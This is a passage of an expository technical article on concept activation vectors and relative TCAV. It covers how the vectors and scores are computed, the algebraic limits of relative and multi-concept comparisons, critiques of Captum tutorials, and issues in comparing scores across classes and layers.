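# Relative TCAV and the validation of concept vectors against random and known human concepts

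## What are a concept vector and a TCAV score?

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal activations that represents something people have a word for, such as stripes, the colour red or a lab coat. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) uses this direction to check whether a prediction depends on the concept, for example whether the network's score for "zebra" rises when its activations move a little toward "striped". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced both the vector and the test in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). At the time, a common way to explain an image classifier was the saliency map, which shades each pixel of one picture by how strongly the prediction responds to it. Unlike a saliency map, a TCAV score covers a whole class of pictures and concerns a concept that the analyst picks. Computing it requires no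 change to the network.

TCAV can produce a vector from any two sets of pictures, and a score from any vector. A score therefore means little until it is compared with something else, whether another concept, a set of random pictures, a repeat of the whole procedure, or a test case with a known answer. This weakness shaped much of the later work on the method.

### Layers, activations, logits and gradients

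An image classifier receives a picture as a list of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below, applies a simple nonlinear function (often replacing negative values with zero) and passes the results on. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. In an image network they usually form a grid with several channels at each position, and TCAV flattens this grid into one list. A 14 by 14 grid with 512 channels gives a list of 100,352 activations. A list of *m* numbers is a point in *m*-dimensional space, so each picture has a position in the layer's activation space, and we can speak of directions in that space.

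The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, which a final step converts into a probability. The analyst picks a middle layer *l*, which divides the network into two parts. The lower part, $f_l$, maps an input $x$ to its activations at layer *l*, and the upper part, $h_{l,k}$, maps those activations to the logit of class *k*.

The gradient of $h_{l,k}$ is a list of *m* rates, one for each activation. Each rate is how fast the logit changes when that activation increases and the others stay fixed. The gradient points in the direction in which the logit increases fastest. Training a network already requires gradients of this kind, so standard software computes them efficiently.

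### From pictures to a vector

The analyst begins with a concept set, a collection of example inputs that show the concept. For "striped" this may be photographs of striped objects. The concept need not be one of the network's class labels, and the pictures need not come from its training data. Nor do there have to be many: Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine in one experiment, and Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, put the average at about 50 per concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled concept images. The analyst also needs counterexamples, usually pictures drawn at random from ordinary data. (Pictures of a rival concept can take their place, which gives a relative CAV.)

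The analyst then runs both sets through the network and records their activations at layer *l*. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of activations, treated as points. It has a list of weights $w$ and an offset $b$, and it assigns a point $a$ to the concept when $w \cdot a + b$ is positive, where $w \cdot a$ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The points where $w \cdot a + b$ is zero form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. The weight list $w$ is perpendicular, or normal, to this boundary and points to the concept's side. Scaled to length one, it is the concept activation vector $v_C^l$.

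The superscript identifies the layer, since each vector applies to only one. The next layer has different activations, and often a different number of them, so it needs its own vector.

### From a vector to a score

Kim and colleagues define the conceptual sensitivity of class *k* to concept *C*, for one input $x$, as a directional derivative:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

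The middle expression is the change in the logit when the picture's activations move a tiny distance $\epsilon$ along the concept vector, divided by that distance. The right-hand expression gives the same number without moving the activations, as the dot product of the gradient and the concept vector. *Detecting Concepts*, Li's textbook chapter on the method, explains the sign of this sensitivity by the angle between the gradient and the concept vector. The sensitivity is positive when the angle is below 90 degrees, which means that moving along the concept vector raises the class's logit, and negative when the angle is above 90 degrees.

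One picture gives one sensitivity. The TCAV score summarises a whole class by counting. Let $n$ be the number of inputs with label *k*, and let $n_+$ be the number of those inputs for which $S_{C,k,l}(x)$ is above zero. Then

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{n_+}{n}$$

which is the fraction of the class's inputs whose conceptual sensitivity is positive. Wenkmann and Garreau give the usual reading: a score near 1 means that the concept shifts predictions toward the class, a low score that it works against the class, and a score near 0.5 that it has no consistent effect. It is easy to read more into the number than that. A score of 0.8 for stripes and zebras does not mean that stripes supply 80 per cent of the evidence for "zebra". It means that for 80 per cent of the zebra pictures a very small step toward "striped" would raise the zebra logit, by a lot or by next to nothing. The formula uses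 only the sign, and Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that takes size into account.

### A worked example

In a layer with only two activations, two striped pictures might have activations (4, 5) and (6, 5), and two random pictures (1, 1) and (3, 1). The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the random pictures' average from the striped pictures' average, which gives (5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4). This vector has length 5, so the unit vector is (0.6, 0.8).

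Suppose the upper part of the network computes the zebra logit as $h = 3a_2 - a_1^2/2$. Its gradient is $(-a_1, 3)$, so the logit always rises with $a_2$. It falls with $a_1$, and falls more steeply when $a_1$ is larger. Five zebra pictures give these results.

| Zebra picture | Activations | Gradient | Conceptual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 4) | (−1, 3) | 1.8 |
| 2 | (2, 3) | (−2, 3) | 1.2 |
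| 3 | (2, 5) | (−2, 3) | 1.2 |
| 4 | (3, 4) | (−3, 3) | 0.6 |
| 5 | (6, 4) | (−6, 3) | −1.2 |

For the first picture, the sensitivity is −1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 1.8. As a check, a step of 0.1 along the vector takes the activations from (1, 4) to (1.06, 4.08) and raises the logit from 11.5 to about 11.68, which matches the expected rise of 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18. Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8.

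The fifth picture has a negative sensitivity because the derivative describes a small step from the picture's current activations, and there, moving further along the first activation lowers the class output more than moving along the second raises it. This does not show that the animal in the picture lacks stripes.

### Which classifier supplies the vector

The example subtracts one average from another. This method, called difference of means, is one of three common estimators. The other two fit a classifier. Logistic regression models the probability that a point belongs to the concept set, and is fitted by choosing the weights that make the observed labels most likely, usually with a penalty on large weights. A linear support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary with the widest empty margin on either side. Only the examples near the boundary affect its direction.

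The choice of concept vector can change the TCAV score. In the worked example, the closest striped and random pictures are (4, 5) and (3, 1), so the widest-margin boundary has the normal (1, 4), or about (0.24, 0.97) at unit length. With that vector, all five zebra pictures have positive sensitivity, and the score rises from 0.8 to 1.0. The SVM gives the first activation little weight because it varies within each set, which makes it a poor guide to the label. But striped pictures still have a higher first activation on average. Weights that separate two groups well may not describe well how the groups differ. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) proposes using a "pattern" vector instead of the classifier's weights, and its appendix proves that this pattern is equivalent to the difference of means when the labels are yes-or-no.

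It is less clear how much this matters on real networks. The example of four points in a plane is contrived, and Wenkmann and Garreau found that the estimators gave very similar vectors in their experiments with images, tables, text and image-text models. They recommend difference of means for getting a stable direction with little computation, and cite Schmalwasser and colleagues, who measured it to be about 46 times faster on average.

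*Navigating Neural Space* reports that SVMs are the most common choice for computing concept vectors. Wenkmann and Garreau report that the official TCAV code defaults to a linear SVM, using SGDClassifier from the Python library scikit-learn, but elsewhere they describe logistic regression as the prominent or default option in the same code. A third-party port, *tcav pytorch*, offers both, as "linear" and "logistic". Captum, Meta's interpretability library for PyTorch networks, also uses SGDClassifier unless the user supplies another classifier. Captum's code doesn't set a loss function, so SGDClassifier uses its default, hinge loss, which makes it a linear SVM. Because the classifier can vary, a paper that says only that it "used TCAV" doesn't fully specify how its vectors were computed.

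Captum also departs from the published formula by not scaling the vector to length one. This doesn't affect the count of positive signs, because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change the sign of its dot products. It does affect the "magnitude" score that Captum returns alongside the count, which the code computes as the average of the dot products. In the worked example, that score would be 0.72 with the unit vector and 3.6 with the unscaled vector (3, 4). The documentation in the same file instead defines the magnitude score as the positive sensitivities' share of the total absolute sensitivity, so a reported score is ambiguous unless the definition is given.

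### Whether a layer encodes a concept and whether a prediction depends on it

Fitting the classifier gives a vector and also an accuracy, which has to be measured on held-out examples that were not used in the fitting. With 100,352 activations and a hundred pictures, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the training pictures perfectly, no matter how they were chosen. Captum holds out 33 per cent of the examples. Kim and colleagues used a held-out set one third the size of the training set.

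If a linear classifier can use a layer's activations to sort new pictures into striped and other, the layer carries information that distinguishes the two sets. Kim and colleagues compared accuracy on held-out pictures across layers and found that simple concepts such as colours scored high throughout the network, while accuracy for more abstract concepts such as objects rose in the higher layers. This fits the older finding that low layers detect edges and similar features, which higher layers combine into objects. Kim and colleagues rightly treat the accuracy as a lower bound on what each layer has learned, because a layer may encode a concept in a curved arrangement that no flat boundary separates well.

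To see what the vectors pick out, they also ranked pictures that were not used in the fitting by the cosine similarity between each picture's activations and a concept vector. When they ranked pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which may reflect the suits and ties in the CEO pictures. When they ranked pictures of neckties by a vector for "model women", pictures of women wearing neckties came first. Such a ranking is an easy way to notice that a concept set contains more than its label suggests. However, it gives no error rate, and viewers may see a match because they expect one.

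None of this shows that a prediction depends on the concept. Suppose the two-activation layer also feeds a second class, with the logit $4a_1 - 3a_2$. The gradient is (4, −3) for every picture, and its dot product with the striped vector (0.6, 0.8) is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The layer still separates striped from random pictures perfectly, but moving the activations along the striped vector does not change this logit. Similarly, a network may encode the colour of the sky in a layer without using it to distinguish a cab from a cucumber. Accuracy is therefore a first check on the vector, while sensitivity measures how the upper part of the network uses it.

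In the same case, a class with no sensitivity to the concept gets a TCAV score of 0, because the score counts only sensitivities greater than zero. A score of 0 normally means that the concept consistently counts against the class. In practice, rounding errors may turn exact zeros into tiny positive or negative values, which the formula treats like any other sensitivities.

### A vector from random pictures

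The procedure produces a vector even when accuracy is poor. If we replace the striped pictures with a second random set, the averages of the two random sets will almost never coincide, so their difference still gives a vector. It will probably be short, which is a fair sign that nothing separates the two sets, but scaling it to length one removes that sign. The classifiers will also find a boundary that fits the training pictures when the layer is large. Their held-out accuracy should be near one half, which would reveal the problem, but neither of the two formulas includes accuracy. Kim and colleagues describe this as a pitfall of their method and add a significance test to guard against it.

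The vector for a real concept also depends partly on chance, because the counterexamples are drawn at random. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) treat the concept vector as a random quantity whose distribution follows from the distribution of the inputs used to compute it.

A meaningless vector can also give an extreme TCAV score. Suppose the network only computes weighted sums after the chosen layer, as is often true of the last layer before the logits. The gradient is then the same for every picture, so every picture in the class has the same sensitivity and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. If the concept examples and counterexamples are random samples of the same size from the same source, swapping them reverses the vector. Both directions are therefore equally likely, and random pictures get a score of 1 about half the time.

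## How does relative TCAV compare concepts with one another?

The original purpose of TCAV was to test whether one concept matters more to a class than other concepts do. Kim and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in November 2017 under the title *TCAV: Relative Concept Importance Testing with Linear Concept Activation Vectors*. The final version, from 2018, dropped "relative" from the title and reduced relative TCAV to a short subsection on extensions, but many of the paper's experiments still rely on it.

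### The measure in the first version

In the first version, Kim and colleagues added the concept vector to a picture's activations, or subtracted it, and ran the rest of the network on the result. They then counted the pictures whose class probability changed, without computing a derivative.

A step of fixed length can change the logit in a different direction from the slope at the starting point. In the earlier worked example, the fourth zebra picture has activations (3, 4), a logit of 7.5 and a sensitivity of 0.6. Adding the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) raises the logit to 7.92. Adding the unscaled vector (3, 4) takes the activations to (6, 8) and lowers the logit to 6, and subtracting it takes them to (0, 0), where the logit is 0. Adding and subtracting the longer vector both lower the logit, so a count based on fixed steps depends on their length, while a count based on the derivative does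 not.

Counting changes in probability also takes the other classes into account, whereas the 2018 measure uses only one class's logit. A class's probability depends on every logit, so the probability of "zebra" can fall while the zebra logit rises, if a step toward "striped" raises the tiger logit even more.

### A vector between two concepts

Kim and colleagues motivate relative vectors with the example of brown and black hair. Pictures of the two differ from random photographs in many of the same ways, such as mostly showing heads. If an analyst learns a vector for each colour against random photographs, the two vectors will therefore point in similar directions, and each will capture more about hair than about its colour.

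For a relative CAV, the linear classifier learns to separate the activations of *C*'s concept set from those of *D*'s, rather than from those of random photographs. The resulting vector $v_{C,D}^l$ points from *D* toward *C*. Relative TCAV is the ordinary TCAV score computed with this vector.

With more than two concepts, relative TCAV compares each concept with all the others pooled. For striped, dotted and meshed textures, the "striped" vector separates striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones. The "dotted" and "meshed" vectors are built the same way, and each of the three vectors has its own score.

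Kim and colleagues also suggest projecting a picture's activations onto the relative vector to measure whether the picture is more relevant to *C* or to *D*. Every picture has such a projection, including one that shows neither concept. Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (2, 1) for *C*'s pictures, (1, 3) for *D*'s, and (0, 0) for random pictures. The difference-of-means vector from *D* to *C* is (1, −2). Its dot product is 0 with the average *C* picture and −5 with the average *D* picture. It is also 0 with the average random picture, which by this measure is therefore as relevant to *C* as the average *C* picture is.

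### What the two scores of a pair can show

Kim and colleagues do not derive the consequences of their definition, but for difference-of-means vectors the algebra is short. Let $\mu_C$, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_R$ be the mean activations of the two concept sets and of a shared set of random pictures. Before any scaling, the ordinary vectors are $u_C = \mu_C - \mu_R$ and $u_D = \mu_D - \mu_R$. The relative vector is

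$$u_{C,D} = \mu_C - \mu_D = (\mu_C - \mu_R) - (\mu_D - \mu_R) = u_C - u_D$$

The random mean cancels, along with everything else the two concepts have in common relative to random pictures, which is the advantage expected in the hair example. The relative vector therefore doesn't depend on which random counterexamples are drawn, though it still depends on which pictures are chosen for *C* and *D*.

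Taking the dot product with the gradient for an input $x$ gives the same relation between sensitivities:

$$S_{C,D}(x) = S_C(x) - S_D(x)$$

The relative sensitivity is positive whenever $S_C(x)$ is larger than $S_D(x)$, whatever the sign of either.

Swapping the concepts reverses the vector, so every sensitivity changes sign. If $n_+$ of the $n$ inputs have a positive relative sensitivity, $n_-$ have a negative one and $n_0$ have exactly zero, then

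$$\text{TCAV}_{C,D} + \text{TCAV}_{D,C} = \frac{n_+}{n} + \frac{n_-}{n} = 1 - \frac{n_0}{n}$$

When no sensitivity is zero, the two scores sum to 1. A chart with 0.9 for *C* beside 0.1 for *D* therefore shows the same result twice, and doesn't mean *C* matters nine times as much as *D*. The same holds for any classifier whose vector reverses when the labels are swapped, including the usual linear SVM and logistic regression.

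The two-activation layer above shows how much a relative score leaves open. Suppose that the gradient is the same for every input. Here $u_C$ is (2, 1), $u_D$ is (1, 3) and the relative vector is (1, −2). Five different gradients give these unscaled sensitivities:

| Gradient | *C* against random | *D* against random | *C* against *D* | Relative score for *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
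| (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| (0.01, 0) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | −3 | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |

Four quite different networks give *C* the maximum relative score of 1. With the gradient (3, 0), both concepts raise the logit, and *C* raises it more. With (1, −1), *C* raises it and *D* lowers it. With (0.01, 0), neither has much effect. With (−1, −1), both lower it, *C* a little less than *D*. In this last case, an analyst who saw only the relative score might well report wrongly that *C* is evidence for the class.

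The opposite failure occurs when the gradient is (1, 1). *C* and *D* both have positive sensitivity for every input when tested against random pictures, so both get a TCAV score of 1 and look equally important. Only the relative test shows that *D* raises the logit more.

The published definition of conceptual sensitivity uses unit vectors, but the identity $u_{C,D} = u_C - u_D$ holds only for unscaled ones. With the gradient (−1, −1), the unit-length sensitivities are −3/√5 (about −1.34) for *C* and −4/√10 (about −1.26) for *D*. *C* now counts against the class more strongly than *D*, although the relative test still favours *C*. This happens because *D*'s mean lies farther from the random mean. Moving from the random mean to *D*'s mean lowers the logit more in total than moving to *C*'s mean, but less per unit of distance. A relative test can therefore rank two concepts differently from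 their ordinary sensitivities, even when both are computed correctly.

### One concept against the rest

The comparison of several concepts has a similar constraint. Take *M* concepts with equally many pictures, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average of their means. The difference-of-means vector for concept *i* against all the others pooled is

$$r_i = \mu_i - \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\mu_j = \frac{M}{M-1}\left(\mu_i - \bar\mu\right)$$

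Each vector is a multiple of the concept's deviation from the common average, and deviations from an average sum to zero. So the *M* vectors sum to zero, and for any input the *M* sensitivities do too. Unless every sensitivity is zero, at least one is positive and at least one is negative.

So some concept must look as if it supports the class, even if none of them affects the model's output. If no input has all its sensitivities at zero, each input has between 1 and *M* − 1 positive sensitivities, so the *M* scores sum to at least 1 and the highest is at least 1/*M*. If the gradient is the same for every input, the highest score is exactly 1. In that case, if an analyst compared three sets of random pictures, at least one of them would score 1.

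The sign rule also holds when the concept sets differ in size or the vectors are scaled to unit length. In both cases, the vectors still sum to zero after each is multiplied by a suitable positive number, so the sensitivities must include both signs unless they are all zero. Separately trained SVMs each find their own boundary, so their vectors don't satisfy this identity exactly and can break the sign rule, though they should come close to it when they resemble differences of means.

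A concept's score also depends on which other concepts the analyst includes, even when the network and the concept's pictures stay the same. With the gradient (−1, −1), *C* had a relative sensitivity of +1 against *D*. If the analyst adds a third concept, *E*, whose pictures have the same mean as random pictures, *E*'s own sensitivity is zero. The average sensitivity of *D* and *E* is then −2, so *C*'s relative sensitivity becomes −3 − (−2) = −1 and its score drops from 1 to 0. *D*'s relative sensitivity is −2.5. *E*'s is +3.5, so *E* has the only positive score of the three, even though it has no effect on the class.

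### When to add a test against random pictures

A relative test is enough when the question is about replacing one concept with another. *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a tutorial for Google's model-analysis tool LIT, tests whether "actor" and "actress" have different effects on the predictions of a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The user collects the sentences that contain "actor", copies each with "actress" in its place, and selects the copies as the "negative slice", LIT's name for the counterexamples of a relative vector. Since the sentences in each pair differ in one word, the difference of means would be the average effect of changing that word on the activations. The tutorial reports no significant result and concludes that the classifier does not seem sensitive to the gendered terms.

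That conclusion is reasonable, but the sample is small. A search of the same data for "acting", "actor" or "actress" had returned only 28 sentences, so the "actor" slice can't have held more than that, and a modest difference could easily go unnoticed. A null result in the relative test also wouldn't show that the words have no influence. In the same tutorial, the 28 sentences about acting scored about 0.91 in an ordinary TCAV test for positive sentiment. Mentions of acting may raise the prediction of positive sentiment a good deal even if the choice between "actor" and "actress" makes little difference. This can happen when $S_C$ and $S_D$ are both large and nearly equal.

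A relative test needs a companion test against random pictures whenever the claim is that a concept supports a class, that a network relies on it, or that a list of concepts contains the important one. The companion test shows whether the favoured concept raises the logit at all, which distinguishes the gradient (3, 0) from (−1, −1) in the table. The analyst also needs it to claim that neither concept matters when a relative score is near 0.5. Because the TCAV score ignores the size of the sensitivities, even both tests together can't rule out a gradient such as (0.01, 0), where *C* is favoured but has almost no effect. Ruling this out requires examining the sensitivities themselves.

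One sensible approach is to test each concept against random pictures, then run the relative comparison among those that pass. Ranking concepts by their ordinary test scores is a poor substitute for the relative comparison, since several concepts can all score 1. Neither test guarantees that the pictures of *C* represent only *C*, because a vector may respond to more than its label suggests (entanglement).

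### Results on two image classifiers

Kim and colleagues ran relative TCAV on two widely used image classifiers from Google, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They tested all layers of GoogLeNet and the last three of Inception V3, using concepts for colours, textures, objects, gender and race. The pictures came from existing labelled collections and an image search engine.

Several results match common sense. Red was important for "fire engine", Siberian huskies for "dogsled" and stripes for "zebra". The zebra comparison tested "striped" against other textures, such as "dotted" and "zigzagged", and "striped" ranked first wherever the vectors passed the authors' significance test. The test removed a layer in which "dotted" had also scored high. The texture concept affected the zebra class in earlier layers as well as late ones.

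Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept to test the "dumbbell" class, and found that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried. Alone, this result shows only how "arms" compared with those concepts. However, in 2015 Mordvintsev and colleagues had used a different method, DeepDream, which alters an image until it strongly excites chosen neurons, and their picture of a dumbbell included an arm holding it. Together, the two findings make a fair case that the network had learned dumbbells partly as things that people hold. The TCAV result is also encouraging for anyone who lacks a large labelled collection, though one success doesn't establish that 30 pictures are generally enough.

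The gender and race results are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues found that "female" was highly relevant to "apron". For "ping-pong ball", they compared Latino, East Asian, African and Caucasian people and report that the result agrees with an earlier qualitative finding by Stock and Cisse, who had linked the class to a particular race. The signal grew stronger toward the network's output. If "female" was compared only with "male", a high score for one necessarily means a low score for the other. The result then shows that the apron logit favours women over men, but not whether a picture of a woman raises that logit compared with a picture of no one. The difference between women and men may be all that matters for a bias audit, since a classifier that treats two groups differently is a problem whichever group it treats as the norm. The stronger claim that the network uses gender to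 recognise aprons also requires the test against random pictures.

The algebra matters most for comparisons without an obvious favourite. In the appendix, Kim and colleagues compare "lacelike", "honeycombed" and "bumpy" textures for the classes "cucumber" and "golf ball", and three kinds of necktie for "suit". People can easily explain whichever texture wins, since a cucumber is bumpy and a golf ball is, in a way, honeycombed. But one of the three concepts would probably have scored highest even for a class that has nothing to do with texture. The zebra, fire engine and dogsled results are stronger evidence because most people would have predicted the winners, and a method that picked winners at random would not have matched those predictions so often.

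### Diabetic retinopathy

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable but sight-threatening disease in which diabetes damages the retina. The network takes a photograph of the back of the eye and predicts a level from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced, "proliferative" form). Doctors grade these photographs by looking for specific signs. Microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, are typical of level 1. HMA, which the paper describes as aneurysms, is more typical of level 2. Doctors also look for scars from laser treatment across the retina. The researchers made each sign a concept, compared the concepts with relative TCAV, and discussed the results with a medical expert.

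At level 4, the network's concept scores matched the doctor's criteria. The signs relevant to that level scored high, and a concept with no diagnostic value scored low.

At level 1, the concept scores only partly matched doctors' knowledge. Microaneurysms scored high, as expected, but HMA also scored relatively high, although doctors take it as a sign of more serious disease. Kim and colleagues connect this with the network's frequent error of grading level 1 eyes as level 2, and HMA appears more often in level 2 images. When the doctor saw the result, she said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight for level 1.

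This is probably the paper's best illustration of what TCAV is for. The doctor needed no knowledge of neural networks to understand the finding, and she drew a specific correction from it. But the finding doesn't fully explain the error. A high level 1 TCAV score for HMA means that a small step toward HMA, and away from the other concepts in the comparison, would raise the network's level 1 logit. That alone would pull predictions toward level 1, but the network erred toward level 2. To explain the mistake, the same step would have to raise the level 2 logit by more, which the level 1 TCAV score doesn't measure. Kim and colleagues also don't report anyone retraining the network with less weight on HMA to see whether the errors went away.

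### Comparisons of several concepts in Captum

Captum handles ordinary and relative TCAV in the same way. The user supplies "experimental sets", each a list of concepts, and Captum trains one classifier per set to separate its concepts from each other. A set of random pictures counts as a concept, so the list [striped, random] gives an ordinary vector, [striped, dotted] gives a relative one, and [striped, zigzagged, dotted] gives a comparison of all three concepts.

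For a set of two concepts, the classifier learns only one list of weights. Captum returns it twice, once with the sign reversed, so that each concept has its own vector. The two concepts' scores therefore mirror each other. Captum's tutorial *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model* uses 50 zebra pictures and three layers of GoogLeNet. "Striped" scores 1 and the random set 0 in all three layers. With another random set, the scores are 0.98 and 0.02 in two of the layers, which is 49 pictures against one. The magnitude scores are equal in size and opposite in sign, for example 1.7528 and −1.7528. The sample output in Captum's reference page, *Concept-based Interpretability*, has the same pattern with less extreme numbers, such as 0.58 and 0.42.

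If "striped" scores 1 and no sensitivity is zero, the random set paired with it must score 0, whatever pictures it contains. The low bar for the random set is therefore not a separate measurement, and it doesn't show that a control came out well.

The same problem affects the tutorial's significance test. The code pairs "striped" with four random sets, collects the four scores for "striped" and the four for its partners, and runs a t-test for two independent samples. When no sensitivity is zero, each partner's score is 1 minus the corresponding score for "striped". The test therefore checks only whether the average score for "striped" differs from 0.5, and it counts every run twice. This makes the t statistic √2 times as large as in a one-sample test on the same four scores, which overstates the certainty of the result. Correcting this would hardly change the conclusion for "striped", whose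 scores are close to 1, but it could change the conclusion for a concept with scores closer to 0.5.

With three or more concepts in a set, the classifier learns a separate list of weights for each. SGDClassifier, Captum's default, trains one classifier per concept against all the others, just as Kim and colleagues do with their pooled sets. The scores then have no fixed sum. In the tutorial's comparison of striped, zigzagged and dotted pictures, each with 120 examples, "striped" scores very high in all three layers and the other two score far lower. The tutorial concludes that "striped" is "an essential concept in predicting zebra". The three-way comparison can't show that by itself, since one of the three would probably score highest anyway. The earlier comparisons with random pictures add evidence that a step from random pictures toward "striped" raises the zebra output for nearly every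 zebra. But "essential" is still too strong, because a positive slope doesn't mean that the network would fail to recognise a zebra without stripes.

The tutorial also replaces the plain gradient, Captum's default, with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between a baseline input and the actual one. It therefore computes a slightly different score from the published one.

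Putting several concepts in one set tests something different from putting them in several pairs. A second Captum tutorial, on a network that judges the sentiment of film reviews, uses pairs throughout. It compares "positive adjectives", short phrases such as "so good", with five different sets of neutral text drawn from poems, and trains a separate classifier for each pair. The score for positive adjectives was high in all five pairs when the inputs were three positive reviews, and relatively low when they were three negative ones. Using five pairs shows whether the result holds when the neutral text changes. A single set of six concepts would instead have compared positive adjectives with all five neutral sets at once and given them a single score.

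The tutorial's result is still weak evidence. With three reviews in each group, a score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The network has a single output and both groups use the same concept vectors, so the gap between the groups can only come from differences in the gradient between sentences.

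## Can scores be compared across classes, layers and models?

Relative TCAV changes the concept vector and keeps the same class logit. Analysts also compare scores for one concept, such as "striped", between zebras and horses, between layers, or between networks.

### Two classes and one vector

When an analyst scores one vector for two classes at the same layer of the same network, both the gradient and the pictures change. Going from zebras to horses, for example, replaces the zebra logit with the horse logit and the zebra pictures with horse pictures. A gap between the scores can come from either change. Computing both sensitivities on the same pictures removes the difference in pictures.

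A score of 0.9 for one class and 0.7 for another doesn't mean that the concept affects the first class more strongly. Suppose that for class A, nine of ten pictures have a sensitivity of 0.01 and the tenth has −5. For class B, seven of ten pictures have a sensitivity of 5 and the other three have −0.01. Class A scores 0.9 with an average sensitivity of about −0.49, and class B scores 0.7 with an average of about 3.5.

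Averages avoid that mistake, but they still describe logits, and the prediction depends on how the logits compare. Most classifiers turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{h_k}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so no probability changes. If a concept has a sensitivity of +4 for every class and every picture, its TCAV score is 1 for every class, but moving along its vector raises every logit equally and so has no effect on any prediction. An analyst who tested the classes one by one might conclude that all of them depend on the concept.

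For a small step along the concept vector, the probability of class *k* changes at the rate

$$p_k\Big(S_k - \sum_j p_j S_j\Big)$$

where $S_k$ is the class's sensitivity. The sum is the average sensitivity of all classes, weighted by their current probabilities. A class gains probability only if its own sensitivity exceeds this average.

A network with only two classes, "zebra" and "horse", might give "zebra" a probability of 0.8 for a zebra picture. Suppose the picture's sensitivity to "striped" is +3 for "zebra" and +5 for "horse". A step of 0.1 toward "striped" then raises the zebra logit by about 0.3 and the horse logit by about 0.5. The odds in favour of "zebra" fall from 4 to about 3.3, and its probability falls from 0.80 to 0.77. TCAV still counts this picture as one where stripes support "zebra".

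The gradient of the logit difference answers the comparative question directly:

$$\nabla\left(h_{\text{zebra}} - h_{\text{horse}}\right) \cdot v = 3 - 5 = -2$$

The negative sign means that a step toward "striped" raises "horse" relative to "zebra". Counting the pictures with a positive value gives a score for the contrast between the classes. The only change to the code is to subtract one logit from the other before taking the gradient. The contrast score can't be worked out from the two ordinary TCAV scores, since both may be 1.

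Like a relative vector, a logit contrast doesn't show whether the concept counts for or against each class. A contrast of −2 could come from sensitivities of 3 for "zebra" and 5 for "horse", or from −7 and −5, where the concept counts against both. The contrast also covers only one rival class. Suppose the sensitivities are 3 and 5, and the network has a third class, "lion", with a sensitivity of −10. If the probabilities are 0.5 for zebra, 0.1 for horse and 0.4 for lion, the weighted average sensitivity is −2, so the zebra probability rises even though it falls relative to the horse probability. The contrast suits questions about why a network chose one class over another. In the diabetic retinopathy case, it is the gradient of the level 2 logit minus the level 1 logit, taken along the HMA vector on level 1 eyes.

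### Variants that use the size of the sensitivity

Several published variants replace the count of signs, but none of the three below makes scores comparable across classes. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses the raw sensitivity. Its reference effects are differences between two sets of probabilities, so it passes each sensitivity through the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. This puts the sensitivities and the reference effects on a similar scale, but it doesn't subtract what the classes have in common. A concept with a sensitivity of +3 for every class gets 0.995 for each of them, although the true change in probability is zero. The function also makes large sensitivities hard to tell apart, since +3 and +5 become 0.995 and 0.9999.

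*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) moves the activations a finite distance along the vector and runs the rest of the network, much as the first version of TCAV did. This gives each picture a sensitivity that accounts for the network's curvature. The class-level score is centred on 0, so a positive value means a positive contribution.

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one. A sensitivity near zero counts as about one half, which makes the score less erratic when the vector varies from run to run. To score a whole class, they divide each picture's sensitivity by its standard deviation across these variations, convert the result to a number between 0 and 1 with the cumulative normal distribution, and average over the pictures. In the version they call calibrated, each picture's number is the probability that its true sensitivity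 is positive, under their assumptions.

This value measures confidence in the sign of the sensitivity. A sensitivity of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.002 gets a value above 0.999, while a sensitivity of 3 with a standard deviation of 3 gets only 0.84. The smaller effect scores higher because its sign is more certain. The method does fix one fault of the original count, in which a picture with zero gradient counted against the concept. Such a picture now gets the neutral value 0.5.

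### Why vectors from different layers are not equivalent

A comparison between layers changes the vector as well as the gradient. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, give a precise definition of when two vectors from different layers would count as the same. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activations $a_1$ of an earlier layer into the activations $a_2$ of a later one. The vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if, for every input,

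$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2$$

In other words, adding the earlier vector and running the network forward must give the same activations as adding the later vector directly.

The condition is very restrictive. It requires $f(a_1 + v_1) - f(a_1)$ to be the same vector $v_2$ wherever the step begins. Differentiating shows that the slope of $f$ must repeat after every step of $v_1$. Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for a differentiable $f$, this is possible only if

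$$f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b$$

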